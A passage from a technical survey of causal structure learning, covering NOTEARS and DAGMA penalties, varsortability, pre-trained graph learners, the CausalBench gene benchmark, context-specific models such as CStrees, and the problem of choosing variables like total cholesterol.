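The number s limits how large the weights can be, and beyond that limit the formula can give zero for a graph with cycles. For the two-variable cycle with s = 1, the penalty is −log(1 − a²b²), or about 0.29 for the coefficients used above. This is close to the NOTEARS value, but the two penalties differ greatly on long cycles because NOTEARS divides the contribution of a route with k arrows by k!, whereas the log-determinant in effect divides it by k. For a single cycle of ten arrows, each with a coefficient of 0.9, the NOTEARS penalty is about 0.0000003 and the DAGMA penalty is about 0.13. Bello and colleagues also found the DAGMA penalty about ten times faster to compute than the NOTEARS penalty.

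Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. Newer work uses NOTEARS as a baseline or borrows its penalty.

### Sorting variables by variance

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, gave a simpler explanation for the success of NOTEARS on simulated data: in common simulations, variance tends to grow along the causal order. Each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds noise of its own. The simulations typically draw coefficients between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, so the inherited variance seldom becomes negligible.

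Suppose A has variance 1, and B equals A plus independent noise of variance 1, so B has variance 2. The graph A → B leaves an error of 1 for A, which has no parents, and 1 for B, a total of 2. The graph B → A leaves 2 for B and 0.5 for A, a total of 2.5. Least squares therefore selects the true graph, even though the two graphs are Markov equivalent. Recording A in millimetres instead of centimetres raises its variance to 100 and changes the totals to 101 and 52. Least squares then selects B → A, so its choice of direction depends on the unit of measurement.

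Reisach and colleagues measure the agreement between variance and causal order with "varsortability", the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. At 0.5, variance gives no information about the order, and at 1, sorting by variance gives a correct causal order. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations.

To show how much this helps, Reisach and colleagues built a simple baseline, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and then runs a sparse regression of each variable on those before it. On simulated graphs with up to 50 variables, it did about as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, another method based on gradient descent. When they rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, sortnregress did no better than a random order. NOTEARS also became far less accurate and no longer recovered even the right equivalence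 class. PC and fast greedy search don't have this problem because their tests and scores don't depend on the units.

Kaiser and Sipos independently reported the same drop for NOTEARS in 2021. Reisach and colleagues show that rescaling the data is an incomplete remedy. In a chain of four variables where every coefficient and every noise variance is 1, the variables have variances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. Rescaling does not change these correlations, so a program can still guess the direction of the chain from their increase. A rule of this kind beat chance on Reisach and colleagues' rescaled simulations.

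Such patterns may be weak or absent in real data. On the protein measurements that Zheng and colleagues used, varsortability was only 0.57. A new method that does well in simulations should therefore at least beat sortnregress.

### Networks trained on simulated graphs

NOTEARS must solve a new optimisation problem for every dataset. A pre-trained structure learner is instead a network trained in advance on many datasets generated from known graphs, and it can predict the graph for a new dataset in a single pass. AVICI (Lorch and colleagues, 2022) is an early example, but it needs a lot of memory for large graphs. *CauScale* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 1,000 variables.

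CauScale receives a table of samples, with values set by intervention marked, and the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives a rough first indication of which variables are directly linked. The network has a data stream for the table and a graph stream for a grid with a cell for every pair of variables. In each of its ten blocks, the data stream compares samples with samples and variables with variables, then passes a summary of the relations between variables to the graph stream. At regular intervals, the network averages neighbouring samples in pairs, which halves the size of the table. It outputs three probabilities for each pair of variables, for no edge and for an arrow in each direction. The network is not constrained to produce a graph without cycles, but no cycles appeared in tests on graphs no larger than those used in training.

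The training graphs had between 10 and 500 variables and one to four times as many edges. The relations were either linear or came from small random neural networks, and the noise was Gaussian. Each dataset had 1,000 samples, with n interventional samples for every observational one, where n is the number of variables. With 100 variables, about 99% of the samples were therefore interventional. Training took about 40 hours on eight graphics processors.

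Peng and colleagues also tested the network on two kinds of relation that were absent from its training data. The table gives the average number of missing, extra and reversed edges.

| Relations in the test data | Used in training | Errors with 100 variables and 400 true edges | Errors with 1,000 variables and 2,000 true edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | yes | 15 | 230 |
| Sigmoid (effects level off) | no | 126 | 1,065 |
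| Polynomial | no | 252 | 3,985 |

An empty graph would have made 400 errors in the smaller setting and 2,000 in the larger, so CauScale did much worse than an empty graph on the large polynomial networks. On linear data with 100 variables, CauScale's mean average precision was 99.6%, and that of SEA, an earlier pre-trained method, was 92.1%. This measure reaches 100% when a method ranks every true edge above every false one. On a graph with 1,000 variables, CauScale took 0.83 seconds, compared with 218 seconds for SEA and about three hours for NOTEARS.

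The network remained accurate when the researchers removed some common causes from the data. Its mean average precision on linear data stayed above 97% with the eight most influential of 100 variables hidden. It also performed well on new types of graph, but less well on new types of noise.

CauScale rescales every variable to a variance of 1, so it cannot sort by variance. It could still learn the pattern in the correlations, or other regularities of the simulator. For example, when Peng and colleagues gave it only observational linear data, it favoured the right direction for 99% of the true edges among 100 variables. Some of this accuracy may arise because the simulator draws variables without parents from a uniform distribution, and non-Gaussian variables can reveal the direction of a linear effect.

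Peng and colleagues trained a second version of CauScale on data from SERGIO, a program that simulates gene activity. Its mean average precision was 54% with 100 genes and 39% with 200, much lower than on the simpler simulations. None of the other methods they tried exceeded 6%. They have not yet tested CauScale on real data.

Yin, Gao and Yu (2025), in *Learning Causal Graphs at Scale*, describe their network, ADAG, as a foundation model, one trained once and then reused for many tasks. Unlike CauScale, it can be trained without the true graphs. It learns to output a matrix W that reconstructs each training dataset with a small squared error, subject to the NOTEARS penalty. The variables in all the datasets must share a graph, or at least a causal order, and the published version handles only linear relations. ADAG might suit a biologist who has a few samples of the same genes from each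 of many tissues. Since it minimises the same squared error as NOTEARS, it may also be sensitive to units.

A network trained only to forecast can also reveal a causal graph. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) infer arrows from how strongly a network's forecasts of a time series depend on each past value. Time order gives each arrow its direction, as long as no effect is instantaneous.

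### The CausalBench test on gene data

*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a large test built from experiments on two human cell lines, K562 and RPE1. The experimenters used a gene-editing tool to suppress one gene in each cell, then measured the activity of many genes there. After quality checks, about 163,000 cells remained for each cell line, of which about 11,000 were untreated. The interventions covered 622 genes in K562 and 383 in RPE1.

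No one knows the true graph, so Chevalley and colleagues set aside a fifth of the cells and used them to check each predicted graph in two ways. First, for every predicted arrow from gene A to gene B, they compared the activity of B in untreated cells and in cells where A was suppressed. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution must shift to become the other, and averaged it over the predicted arrows. A higher average is better.

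The other check is for missed effects. Chevalley and colleagues sampled pairs of genes, A and B, with no directed path from A to B in the predicted graph, and tested whether suppressing A changed B. The false omission rate is the share of these pairs with a significant change. Even a perfect graph would have a rate of about 5%, because the tests use a 5% significance level.

Neither check distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones. If A affects B and B affects C, a false arrow from A to C can get a high score. Chevalley and colleagues also compared the predictions with databases of known interactions, but these are incomplete and biased towards well-studied genes.

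They ranked twelve methods and variants by the two statistical measures combined. The table shows six of them.

| Method | Uses the interventions | Rank on K562 | Rank on RPE1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRNBoost, which predicts each gene from all the others | no | 1 | 2 |
| sortnregress | no | 3 | 1 |
| DCDI-G, a gradient method | yes | 2 | 3 |
| Greedy equivalence search | no | 5 | 11 |
| GIES, greedy search extended to interventions | yes | 7 | 12 |
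| PC | no | 8 | 5 |

Methods that used the interventions did no better overall than those that ignored them, although in theory interventions should narrow down the possible graphs. For example, GIES ranked below ordinary greedy search on both cell lines. GRNBoost, which is not designed to find causes, did well mainly because it missed few effects, but many of its arrows had little support.

Chevalley and colleagues interpret the high rank of sortnregress as evidence that variance carries some information about real gene networks. Another explanation is that the score favours the method, because the Wasserstein distance is larger for genes whose activity varies more, and sortnregress always points its arrows towards such genes.

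The test also put some methods at a disadvantage. Most could not handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues split the genes into subsets, ran these methods on each subset and combined the results. Genes outside a subset then become hidden causes, and no arrow can connect genes in different subsets. Genes can also regulate one another in loops, which most of the methods cannot represent. The rankings therefore reflect how well existing programs work on such data but do not settle whether interventions are useful in principle.

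Later results suggest that they are. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find better methods for this kind of data. One of the top performers, now known as Mean Difference, ranks the possible arrows from gene A to gene B by how much the average activity of B changes when A is suppressed. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* extends such data with a model's predictions for experiments nobody has carried out. Adding these predictions lowered the false omission rate of leading methods from the contest.

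### Simulated and real cells compared

In *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, Sprengel and Velten (2026) tested five methods on simulated and real cells, and a sixth on real cells only. In their easiest simulation, which had ten genes, each suppressed in turn, the pre-trained AVICI scored 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. DCDI scored 0.90, Mean Difference 0.80 and GRNBoost 0.53. Causal theory would suggest this ranking, since AVICI and DCDI, unlike Mean Difference, can separate direct from indirect effects.

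The ranking changed when Sprengel and Velten simulated 40 genes and added measurement noise like that in real single-cell data, where many active genes register as zero. DCDI and AVICI had been the most accurate without noise, but both lost much of their accuracy, and Mean Difference did better. A good result on simulated graphs shows that a method can recover the true graph when the data follow the simulator's rules. Simulated tests can also expose a faulty method, because the right answer is known. But a good result on them does not justify choosing a method for real cells, since realistic noise and a larger network were enough here to reverse the ranking.

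Sprengel and Velten tested the methods on real data from melanoma cells with 221 suppressed genes. Mean Difference again tended to score highest, partly because the evaluation rewards arrows between genes where suppressing one changes the other, and Mean Difference selects arrows on almost the same basis. But it also did well in the noisy simulation, where the true graph was known, which suggests that the evaluation is not the only reason for its high scores.

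AVICI's results are the closest available evidence of how a network like CauScale might perform on real cells. On 40 genes chosen for their clear measurements, a version of AVICI trained on simulated gene data usually ranked second or third among the methods tested. On random sets of 40 genes, most methods scored lower, and many scores were close to those of random guessing.

The methods also disagreed with one another. On the 40 chosen genes, the two most similar graphs shared 28% of their combined edges, and both came from variants of DCDI. On all 221 genes, no two graphs shared more than 4.8% of theirs.

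## Graphs whose edges hold only in some contexts

All the methods described so far treat an edge as present or absent in the whole dataset. But in the garden, the sprinkler makes no difference to the lawn on rainy mornings, and an ordinary causal graph cannot show this exception. Such exceptions can reveal the direction of arrows that ordinary independence tests cannot determine, and an algorithm that ignores them can get other arrows backwards.

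The technical term is context-specific independence. X is independent of Y given C in the context S = s if

P(x | y, c, s) = P(x | c, s)

for all values x, y and c. Ordinary conditional independence requires this for every value of S, while the context-specific kind requires it only for the particular value s. Hyttinen, Pensar and colleagues (2018), in *Structure Learning for Bayesian Networks over Labeled DAGs*, give the example of income and weather, which are independent for a clerk but not for a farmer.

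### Labelled graphs, staged trees and CStrees

The simplest way to show contexts is to write them on the edges. *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Pensar, Nyman and colleagues, 2013) introduced labelled graphs, in which the label on an arrow from X to Y lists the values of Y's other parents for which X makes no difference to Y. In the paper's example, a guard has to tell workers, visitors and spies apart by their gender and whether they wear a badge. Spies always wear one, visitors never do, and female workers wear one more often than male workers. Gender therefore affects badge-wearing only among workers, so the arrow from gender to badge gets the label {spy, visitor}.

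The label also reduces the number of parameters from 11 to 9. Without it, the model needs two free probabilities for the type of person, three for gender (one per type) and six for the badge (one per combination of type and gender). With the label, the badge needs only four: two for workers and one each for spies and visitors.

In the garden, the arrow from sprinkler to lawn has the label "rain", and the arrow from rain to lawn has the label "sprinkler on". The lawn then has the same chance of being wet in three of the four combinations of rain and sprinkler, so the model needs only two probabilities for the lawn instead of four.

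A staged tree shows contexts by branching on one variable after another, for example first on whether it rained and then on whether the sprinkler ran. Each node stands for one combination of values of the variables branched on so far. Nodes at the same level belong to the same stage if the next variable has the same distribution at each of them. Staged trees are very flexible, but a tree for p yes-or-no variables has on the order of 2ᵖ nodes, which makes it hard to read even when p is small.

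*Representation of Context-Specific Causal Models with Observational and Interventional Data* (Duarte and Solus, 2021) introduced a more restricted version, the CStree. Each stage of a CStree must consist of all the nodes that share particular values of certain variables, such as all the histories with rain. Those values are the stage's context.

The lawn shows how the three models differ. Its table has four rows, one for each combination of rain and sprinkler, and there are 15 ways to group them. A staged tree allows all 15. A labelled graph allows 12. It excludes the three in which a group consists of just two rows that differ in both variables, such as "neither" and "both", because equal probabilities in those two rows would not be an independence. A CStree allows eight, because it also excludes the four groupings that put three rows together. No single context describes exactly three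 of the four rows. The true grouping for the lawn is one of these four, so a CStree can express that the sprinkler doesn't matter when it rains, or that rain doesn't matter when the sprinkler is on, but not both. It therefore needs three probabilities for the lawn, while a labelled graph needs two.

In return, CStrees have a simpler theory. Duarte and Solus prove that any CStree can be rewritten as a collection of ordinary causal graphs, one for each context in a list. Two CStrees are equivalent if they have the same contexts and their graphs for each context have the same skeleton and v-structures. This extends Verma and Pearl's rule for ordinary graphs. Each graph in the collection describes only its own context, just as a graph of how a language model processes one prompt may not hold for another prompt.

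### An example with four variables

Rios, Markham and Solus (2024), in *Scalable Structure Learning for Sparse Context-Specific Causal Systems*, use an example with four yes-or-no variables, in the order X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄. It has the following independences:

- X₂ is independent of X₁.
- X₃ is independent of X₁ when X₂ = 1.
- X₄ is independent of X₂ when (X₁, X₃) is (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1).

Only the independence of X₁ and X₂ holds in every context, so an ordinary graph needs all the other arrows: X₁ → X₃, X₂ → X₃, X₁ → X₄, X₂ → X₄ and X₃ → X₄. The table gives the number of free probabilities.

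| Variable | Full table | Ordinary graph | CStree |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| X₃ | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| X₄ | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 10 |

X₁ and X₂ have four combinations, but the two with X₂ = 1 give X₃ the same probability, so X₃ needs only three probabilities. For X₄, each of the three listed contexts merges two of the eight combinations of X₁, X₂ and X₃. The two combinations with X₁ = 0 and X₃ = 0 stay separate, so X₄ needs five probabilities.

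To turn this into a labelled graph, we label each arrow with the values of the other parents for which the arrow has no effect. The arrow X₁ → X₃ has no effect when X₂, the other parent of X₃, equals 1, so its label is {1}. The arrow X₂ → X₄ has no effect when the other parents, X₁ and X₃, have the values (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1), so X₂ affects X₄ directly only when X₁ and X₃ are both 0. The first two pairs cover every case with X₁ = 1, written (1, ∗), and the first and third cover every case with X₃ = 1, written (∗, 1), so the label is {(1, ∗), (∗, 1)}.

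The contexts also determine the direction of an arrow. In the ordinary graph, X₄'s parents are X₃ and the parents of X₃, so the arrow between X₃ and X₄ is reversible and observational data can't determine its direction. But among cases with X₂ = 1, X₁ and X₃ are independent and X₄ depends on both, so X₁ → X₄ ← X₃ is a v-structure. Reversing the arrow between X₃ and X₄ would remove this v-structure, so the reversed model is not equivalent. Assuming that the independences don't come from effects that happen to cancel, the observational data are now enough to direct all five arrows.

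### How contexts can mislead the PC algorithm

An algorithm that doesn't look for contexts can have problems beyond missing this extra information. Hyttinen and colleagues give an example with four variables, in which X affects Z, Z affects Y, and a fourth variable, A, affects both Z and Y. When A = 0, X has no effect on Z. When A = 1, Z has no effect on Y. One of the two links between X and Y is therefore always missing, so X never affects Y.

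X and Y are therefore independent, although X affects Z and Z affects Y. The PC algorithm deletes the edge between X and Y without conditioning on Z, so it concludes that Z is a collider and draws an arrow from Y to Z, when the true arrow runs from Z to Y. This failure of faithfulness occurs for every choice of probabilities that respects the two labels, whereas the effects of the birth control pill cancel only if their coefficients match.

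Hyttinen and colleagues measured how often this happens in 300 random labelled graphs with ten yes-or-no variables. They gave the algorithms the exact probabilities, so there were no sampling errors. On graphs with labels, PC found 3,276 edges, directed 2,243 of them correctly and reversed 103. A modified version that looks for independences within contexts directed 2,319 correctly and reversed none. On graphs without labels, the two versions performed identically.

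The modified version has to run tests in every possible context. These tests are reliable when the probabilities are known exactly, but with real data each context contains only some of the samples. Rios and colleagues argue that the additional tests could introduce more errors than PC already makes. Their own algorithm uses only PC's ordinary tests and finds the contexts by scoring.

### Searching for a CStree

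The algorithm by Rios and colleagues first runs PC to narrow down each variable's possible parents. A variable's candidate parents are its neighbours in PC's output, except those PC identified as its effects.

The next step is to find a good causal order. If we know the order, we can choose the contexts for each variable separately, because they can only involve candidate parents that come earlier. Trying every order is feasible for up to about seven variables, according to the documentation of CSlearn, the method's software package. Seven variables have 5,040 orders, and 37 variables have more than 10⁴³. The algorithm instead uses a Markov chain to move through the orders at random. At each step, it picks a variable, scores the order with that variable in every possible position, and chooses a position with probability proportional to the score. Orders with high scores come up more often,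 and the algorithm keeps the best one it has visited.

In the last step, it scores every allowed set of contexts for each variable and selects the best. This search is exact only for the chosen order and the candidates that PC left.

The score rewards a set of contexts for fitting the data and penalises it for having too many separate probabilities. Suppose the garden's owner has recorded ten rainy mornings without the sprinkler and ten with it, and the lawn was wet on nine of each ten. Should the two cases share a probability? If every value of an unknown probability is equally likely beforehand, a sequence of a wet and b dry mornings has an average likelihood of

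a! · b! / (a + b + 1)!

With separate probabilities, this gives (1/110)² = 1/12,100. With a shared probability, it gives 1/3,990, so the data favour sharing by a factor of about three. If the lawn had been wet on only five of the ten mornings with the sprinkler, the data would favour separate probabilities by a factor of about 2.7. Rios and colleagues use a more general form of this score, which gives equivalent CStrees the same value.

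Two limits make the search practical. The first restricts each variable's parents to a list of candidates chosen in advance. The order determines which candidates come before the variable, so the algorithm computes a score for every subset of them beforehand and looks up these scores at each step of the Markov chain. The idea comes from *Efficient Sampling and Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks* (2018), which applied it to ordinary graphs. For n variables with up to K parents each, choosing K candidates in advance reduces the growth of the search from nᴷ to 2ᴷ. With 500 variables and K = 10, nᴷ is about 10²⁷ and 2ᴷ is 1,024.

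The other limit is on the contexts, each of which may involve at most two variables. Rios and colleagues worked out how many possibilities remain. For yes-or-no variables, the count goes as follows:

- Choose one of the i candidates to look at first. For each of its two values, either stop or look at one of the other i − 1 candidates. That gives i options per value, so i² for each first candidate and i³ in total.
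- Subtract i(i − 1)/2, because when both values lead to the same second candidate, either of the two could have come first.
- Add 1 for the case in which no candidate matters.

Four candidates therefore give 64 − 6 + 1 = 59 possibilities, and ten give 956, which is few enough to check them all. Hyttinen and colleagues don't limit the contexts in their labelled graphs this way, and they count 27 million label structures for four yes-or-no parents.

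By the same counting argument, a yes-or-no variable can have at most three parents under this limit, and if it has three, one of them must act as a switch that determines which of the other two matters. The limit therefore excludes any variable that responds to three causes at once. It also excludes the four-variable example, because X₄ depends on X₂ when X₁ and X₃ are both 0, which makes a context of three variables. Rios and colleagues would like to raise the limit to three or four, but they would first have to solve a harder counting problem.

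### Accuracy, speed and the ALARM data

Rios and colleagues tested their method on simulated CStrees with 5, 10, 15 and 20 yes-or-no variables, using ten random models of each size and between 250 and 10,000 samples. They measured how far the learned probability distribution was from the true one with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. At every size, the CStrees learned from 250 samples were closer to the true distribution than an ordinary graph that PC learned from 10,000. With 20 variables and 10,000 samples, the divergence of the CStrees was practically zero, although the distribution covers about a million possible outcomes.

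These models were well suited to the method, because none of their contexts had more than two variables. With ten variables and 250 samples, the median divergence was about 0.2. Hyttinen and colleagues had reached about 0.1 in their best case with an exact search and 200 samples. The two studies simulated different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the faster method is somewhat less accurate.

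The gain in speed is clearer. On simulated data with 500 variables and 1,000 samples, the median running time was 15 minutes, about half of it spent on PC. The exact search by Hyttinen and colleagues can handle up to four parents per variable and takes hours even with fewer than 50 variables.

Both groups also used ALARM, a standard artificial data set. According to bnlearn's *ALARM monitoring system (synthetic) data set*, the network that generates the data was designed to produce alarm messages for patient monitoring. The network's designers chose all 37 of its variables, each of which has two to four values. In one of its context-specific independences, interference from an electrocautery device, which surgeons use to seal blood vessels, does not affect the heart rate shown by an electrocardiogram when the patient's heart rate is low.

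The method of Rios and colleagues took 14 seconds on 20,000 samples of these data, compared with about seven hours for the earlier exact search. The graph it returned had 41 edges, while the true network has 46. Twelve of the edges had labels, which together expressed 16 independences that an ordinary graph could not.

The two programs were solving different problems, though. The exact search considers far more combinations of contexts, while the faster method can't fully represent some of the variables in ALARM, which have up to four parents. The similar numbers of edges also don't show how many of the 41 are correct.

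The current version of the software is at least as fast. The *Alarm data* example in CSlearn's documentation took 8.3 seconds to run PC, compute the scores and take 5,000 steps of the Markov chain, not counting the final search for contexts. CSlearn can also choose the candidate parents with GRaSP, another algorithm for learning ordinary graphs, instead of PC.

That option may be important, because PC can exclude a true parent. In the airlock example, PC wrongly directs the arrow from Y to Z. Z therefore drops out of the list of Y's candidate parents, and neither the search over orders nor the final search can bring it back. Rios and colleagues mention that one could use PC's skeleton and ignore its arrowheads. This would keep Z on the list, but the lists would be longer and the search slower.

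Measuring accuracy on the distribution would not reveal this mistake. A CStree with an arrow from Y to Z can match the true distribution in the airlock example exactly, because both directions fit the same context-specific independences. But the two models give different predictions for interventions. With the probabilities that Hyttinen and colleagues use, and with A = 0, the true probability that Y = 1 is 0.9 when Z is set to 0 and 0.8 when Z is set to 1. The reversed model predicts 0.81 in both cases, because in it Z has no effect on Y.

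A better test would compare the causal effects that the learned and true models imply. *Context-specific causal discovery for categorical data using staged trees* proposes such a measure for staged trees, based on how closely two trees' causal statements agree. The simulations of Rios and colleagues show that their method learns distributions quickly and well, which is useful for prediction, but they are weaker evidence that the arrows it learns are correct.

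### Contexts that the system itself influences

Sometimes the context is a recorded fact about each case, such as a patient's age or the region a measurement comes from. *Contextual Directed Acyclic Graphs* describes a neural network that takes such facts as input and outputs a separate graph for each case. Splitting the data by context and learning a graph on each part may be simpler, but it can give wrong results when the other variables influence the context.

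*Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (2024) uses soil moisture to illustrate the problem. When soil is dry, its moisture depends on latent heat, the energy that evaporation carries away. Wet soil has no such feedback. The context here is whether the soil is dry or wet, which itself depends on the weather because rain can make dry soil wet. Such a context variable is called endogenous because it is part of the system under study.

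Suppose that rain and heat are independent, that each week has an even chance of being rainy and an even chance of being hot, and that the soil is wet after rainy, cool weeks and dry after all others. Among the dry-soil weeks, half of the hot weeks were rainy but none of the cool ones were, so rain and heat appear linked even though neither affects the other. As with the bell and the two coins, this happens because soil moisture is a collider, and selecting the dry-soil weeks conditions on it. The wet-soil weeks were all rainy and cool, so neither variable changes among them and we can't test for a link.

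Pooling all the weeks avoids the selection but yields a single graph for both contexts, so an edge between latent heat and soil moisture would not show that the feedback is limited to dry soil. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* concludes that both approaches can be uninformative. It proposes an algorithm that adapts its tests to the context, with a proof that the algorithm is correct under stated assumptions.

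A CStree also avoids splitting the data, since it is a single model of all the variables. In the four-variable example, X₃ is part of the context for X₄ and is itself affected by X₁. But the contexts for a variable can only involve variables that come earlier in the order. Representing the soil feedback would require separate variables for yesterday's moisture and today's, so that yesterday's could be the context for today's.

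### Contexts that nobody recorded

In other cases the context is missing from the data. Rabel and Runge (2025), in *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts*, give as examples a device that changes its internal state and a closed window that stops the exchange of heat between a room and the outdoors. They are mainly interested in climate data, which is measured at many places and times. They want to learn whether the causal graph changes within a dataset and, if so, which links change.

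Rabel and Runge identify two problems with the obvious approach, which is to find the regimes first and then learn a graph for each one. A regime is a stretch of time or a region of space in which the graph stays the same. One could find regimes by looking for abrupt changes in the data or by clustering similar data points.

The number of regimes can grow exponentially with the number of links that switch on and off. In one example, the data lie on a grid of 100 by 100 locations, where one link exists only in the southern half and another only in the eastern half. These two links divide the map into four quadrants with four different graphs. In general, k links that switch independently produce up to 2ᵏ graphs, even though each switch affects a single link and has only two states. Ten switches give 1,024 possible graphs, and twenty give more than a million. Even with ten, each graph would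 have fewer than ten of the 10,000 locations if they were spread evenly.

The other problem, which gets worse with more data, is that no method recovers the regimes perfectly, so some points end up in the wrong one. Suppose two variables have a correlation of 0.8 in one regime and are independent in another, and that 2% of the points assigned to the second regime belong to the first. If the means and variances are the same in both regimes, the points assigned to the second will show a correlation of about 0.016. With 1,000 points, a test at the 5% level detects only correlations above about 0.06, so it will usually find no link, which is correct. With 100,000 points, the threshold drops to about 0.006, and the test will almost certainly detect a link that doesn't exist in that regime.

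A longer record often contains more regime changes as well as more points between them, so the independence tests tend to improve faster than the assignment of points to regimes. More data would help if both improved at the same rate, but in Rabel and Runge's experiments, methods that begin by recovering the regimes became substantially worse on large datasets.

They instead examine each link separately and postpone the question of when it changed. Their independence test has three possible results instead of the usual two: the variables are independent in all regimes, dependent in all regimes, or dependent in some and independent in others.

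A simplified version shows why such a test doesn't need the exact regimes. It divides a long record into short blocks of consecutive measurements and calculates the correlation between two variables in each block. If regimes usually last much longer than a block, most blocks lie within a single regime. Correlations scattered around a single value then suggest independence if that value is zero, and a constant link otherwise. Two clusters, one of them around zero, suggest a link that holds only in some regimes. The test can detect these clusters without assigning each block to a regime.

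Existing algorithms, including PC and Fast Causal Inference, can then work with these results almost unchanged. One change in the system can alter many test results, because if the link from X to Z disappears, X also loses its connection to everything it affects only through Z. A further step therefore determines which changes in the results come from the same switch. The output is a single graph with the changing links marked. It resembles a labelled graph, except that the marks do not refer to values of a recorded variable. With k switches, the method has to detect k local changes and never needs to separate the data into 2ᵏ groups. Knowing which links change also makes it easier to find when or where they change, because one can concentrate on the variables involved.

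The approach depends on regimes having some pattern, such as lasting for a while or covering a connected area. Rabel and Runge prove that no method can detect every possible kind of change from data alone. If a link switched on and off at random from one measurement to the next, every block would contain a similar mixture, and the link would look constant but weak. Their experiments mostly used linear relations without hidden common causes, and only the presence of a link changed. In real climate data, the strength of a link or the amount of noise may also change, and the test would have to distinguish these changes from a link disappearing.

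## Total cholesterol and the problem of choosing the variables

Every method described so far starts with variables that somebody has already chosen. The designers of the ALARM network picked its 37 variables, and a gene study covers whichever genes the experimenters could measure. If the variables are poorly chosen, the question of what one does to another can have no answer, however much data there is.

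The standard example is total cholesterol, which doctors once considered an important cause of heart disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts that researchers tested this by assigning patients to diets that raised or lowered total cholesterol. A higher total led to more heart disease in some experiments and less in others. Total cholesterol consists mainly of LDL and HDL cholesterol. LDL is usually thought to raise the risk of heart disease and HDL to lower it, but a diet that raises either one raises the total.

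### Two diets with the same total

Suppose a patient's risk of heart disease, in per cent, is 0.1 × LDL − 0.1 × HDL (the numbers are invented). A patient with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50 has a total cholesterol of 180 and a risk of 8%. A diet that raises LDL to 150 brings the total to 200 and raises the risk to 10%. A diet that instead raises HDL to 70 also brings the total to 200, but lowers the risk to 6%. Setting total cholesterol to 200 therefore has no single effect on heart disease.

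In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous. In their hypothetical example, each kind of cholesterol is either high or low, and the total is medium when exactly one kind is high.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of the population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 10% |
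| low | high | medium | 32% | 80% |
| high | high | high | 8% | 30% |

Among people with medium total cholesterol, 61% have heart disease. But if we set everyone's total to medium, the rate could be 10% or 80%, depending on which kind of cholesterol we make high. A randomised trial would not expose the problem. If the trial's drug left everyone with high HDL and low LDL, the rate would be 10%, and the data would not show that another drug could produce the same total and a rate of 80%. Dong points out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that the ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error.

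Ambiguity can also mislead structure learning. Spirtes and Scheines add two more diseases, one caused only by HDL and the other only by LDL. Suppose a researcher records these diseases, heart disease and total cholesterol, but not HDL or LDL. The two added diseases are independent of each other, but both are correlated with the total. This is the pattern of a collider, so an algorithm that allows for hidden causes infers that the total causes neither disease. Yet raising the total by raising HDL increases the risk of the HDL disease from 20% to 90%. The four recorded variables form 12 possible pairs of cause and effect, and the usual reasoning rules out an effect in six of them. Once Spirtes and Scheines allow for ambiguous interventions, they can rule out only two and answer "can't tell" for the other ten.

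In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total, and is 10% when the total is low, 30% when it is medium and 80% when it is high. Setting the total to medium now gives a 30% risk whichever combination of LDL and HDL produces it, so the total is a good variable for studying heart disease, though still a bad one for studying the HDL disease. But this version violates faithfulness. LDL and HDL become irrelevant to heart disease once the total is known, and the graph does not imply this because both have arrows to heart disease. The usual assumption of faithfulness would therefore exclude the case in which the total works, so Spirtes and Scheines have to relax it.

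Reversing the arrow, so that it runs from heart disease to cholesterol, may not resolve the ambiguous case. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) examines a similar example, in which total cholesterol and heart disease are correlated, and finds that neither direction gives a valid model. Perhaps no causal graph over just these two variables is adequate.

### The same system in different variables

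The total discards information, since nobody can recover LDL and HDL from it. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, shows that new variables can cause trouble even when they keep all the information. He considers two particles with independent positions P₁ and P₂, each with variance 1, and describes them with two mixtures:

- C = 2P₁ + P₂
- D = P₁ + 2P₂

Anyone who knows C and D can calculate the positions, so the two descriptions are equivalent. But C and D have a correlation of 0.8, even though neither causes the other and they have no hidden common cause. Changing one variable in either description changes both variables in the other. Moving one particle changes both C and D, and raising C by 3 without changing D requires moving the first particle by 2 and the second by −1. Spirtes also shows that describing a system by mixtures of this kind can turn a single arrow between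 two variables into a cycle with correlated noise.

The particles are in different places, which may make their positions seem to be the real variables. Spirtes accepts this as a reason to prefer the positions, but location seldom helps with the choice in biology or the social sciences. For example, LDL and HDL circulate in the same blood, and inflation and national income belong to the same economy. He adds that a drug could plausibly change total cholesterol without changing the difference between LDL and HDL.

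This possibility affects which graph an algorithm would learn. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that LDL (L) and HDL (H) are independent Gaussian variables with the same variance, and that heart disease is a continuous score, R = L − H + noise. We can also describe cholesterol by the total, T = L + H, and the gap, G = L − H, or by the total and either L or H. The table shows what the PC algorithm would find with unlimited data.

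| Variables | Equation for R | Effect on R of raising T by 1 | Graph found |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, H, R | L − H + noise | T is not in the model | L → R ← H |
| T, G, R | G + noise | 0 | G – R, with T unconnected |
| T, L, R | 2L − T + noise | −1 | T → L ← R |
| T, H, R | T − 2H + noise | +1 | T → H ← R |

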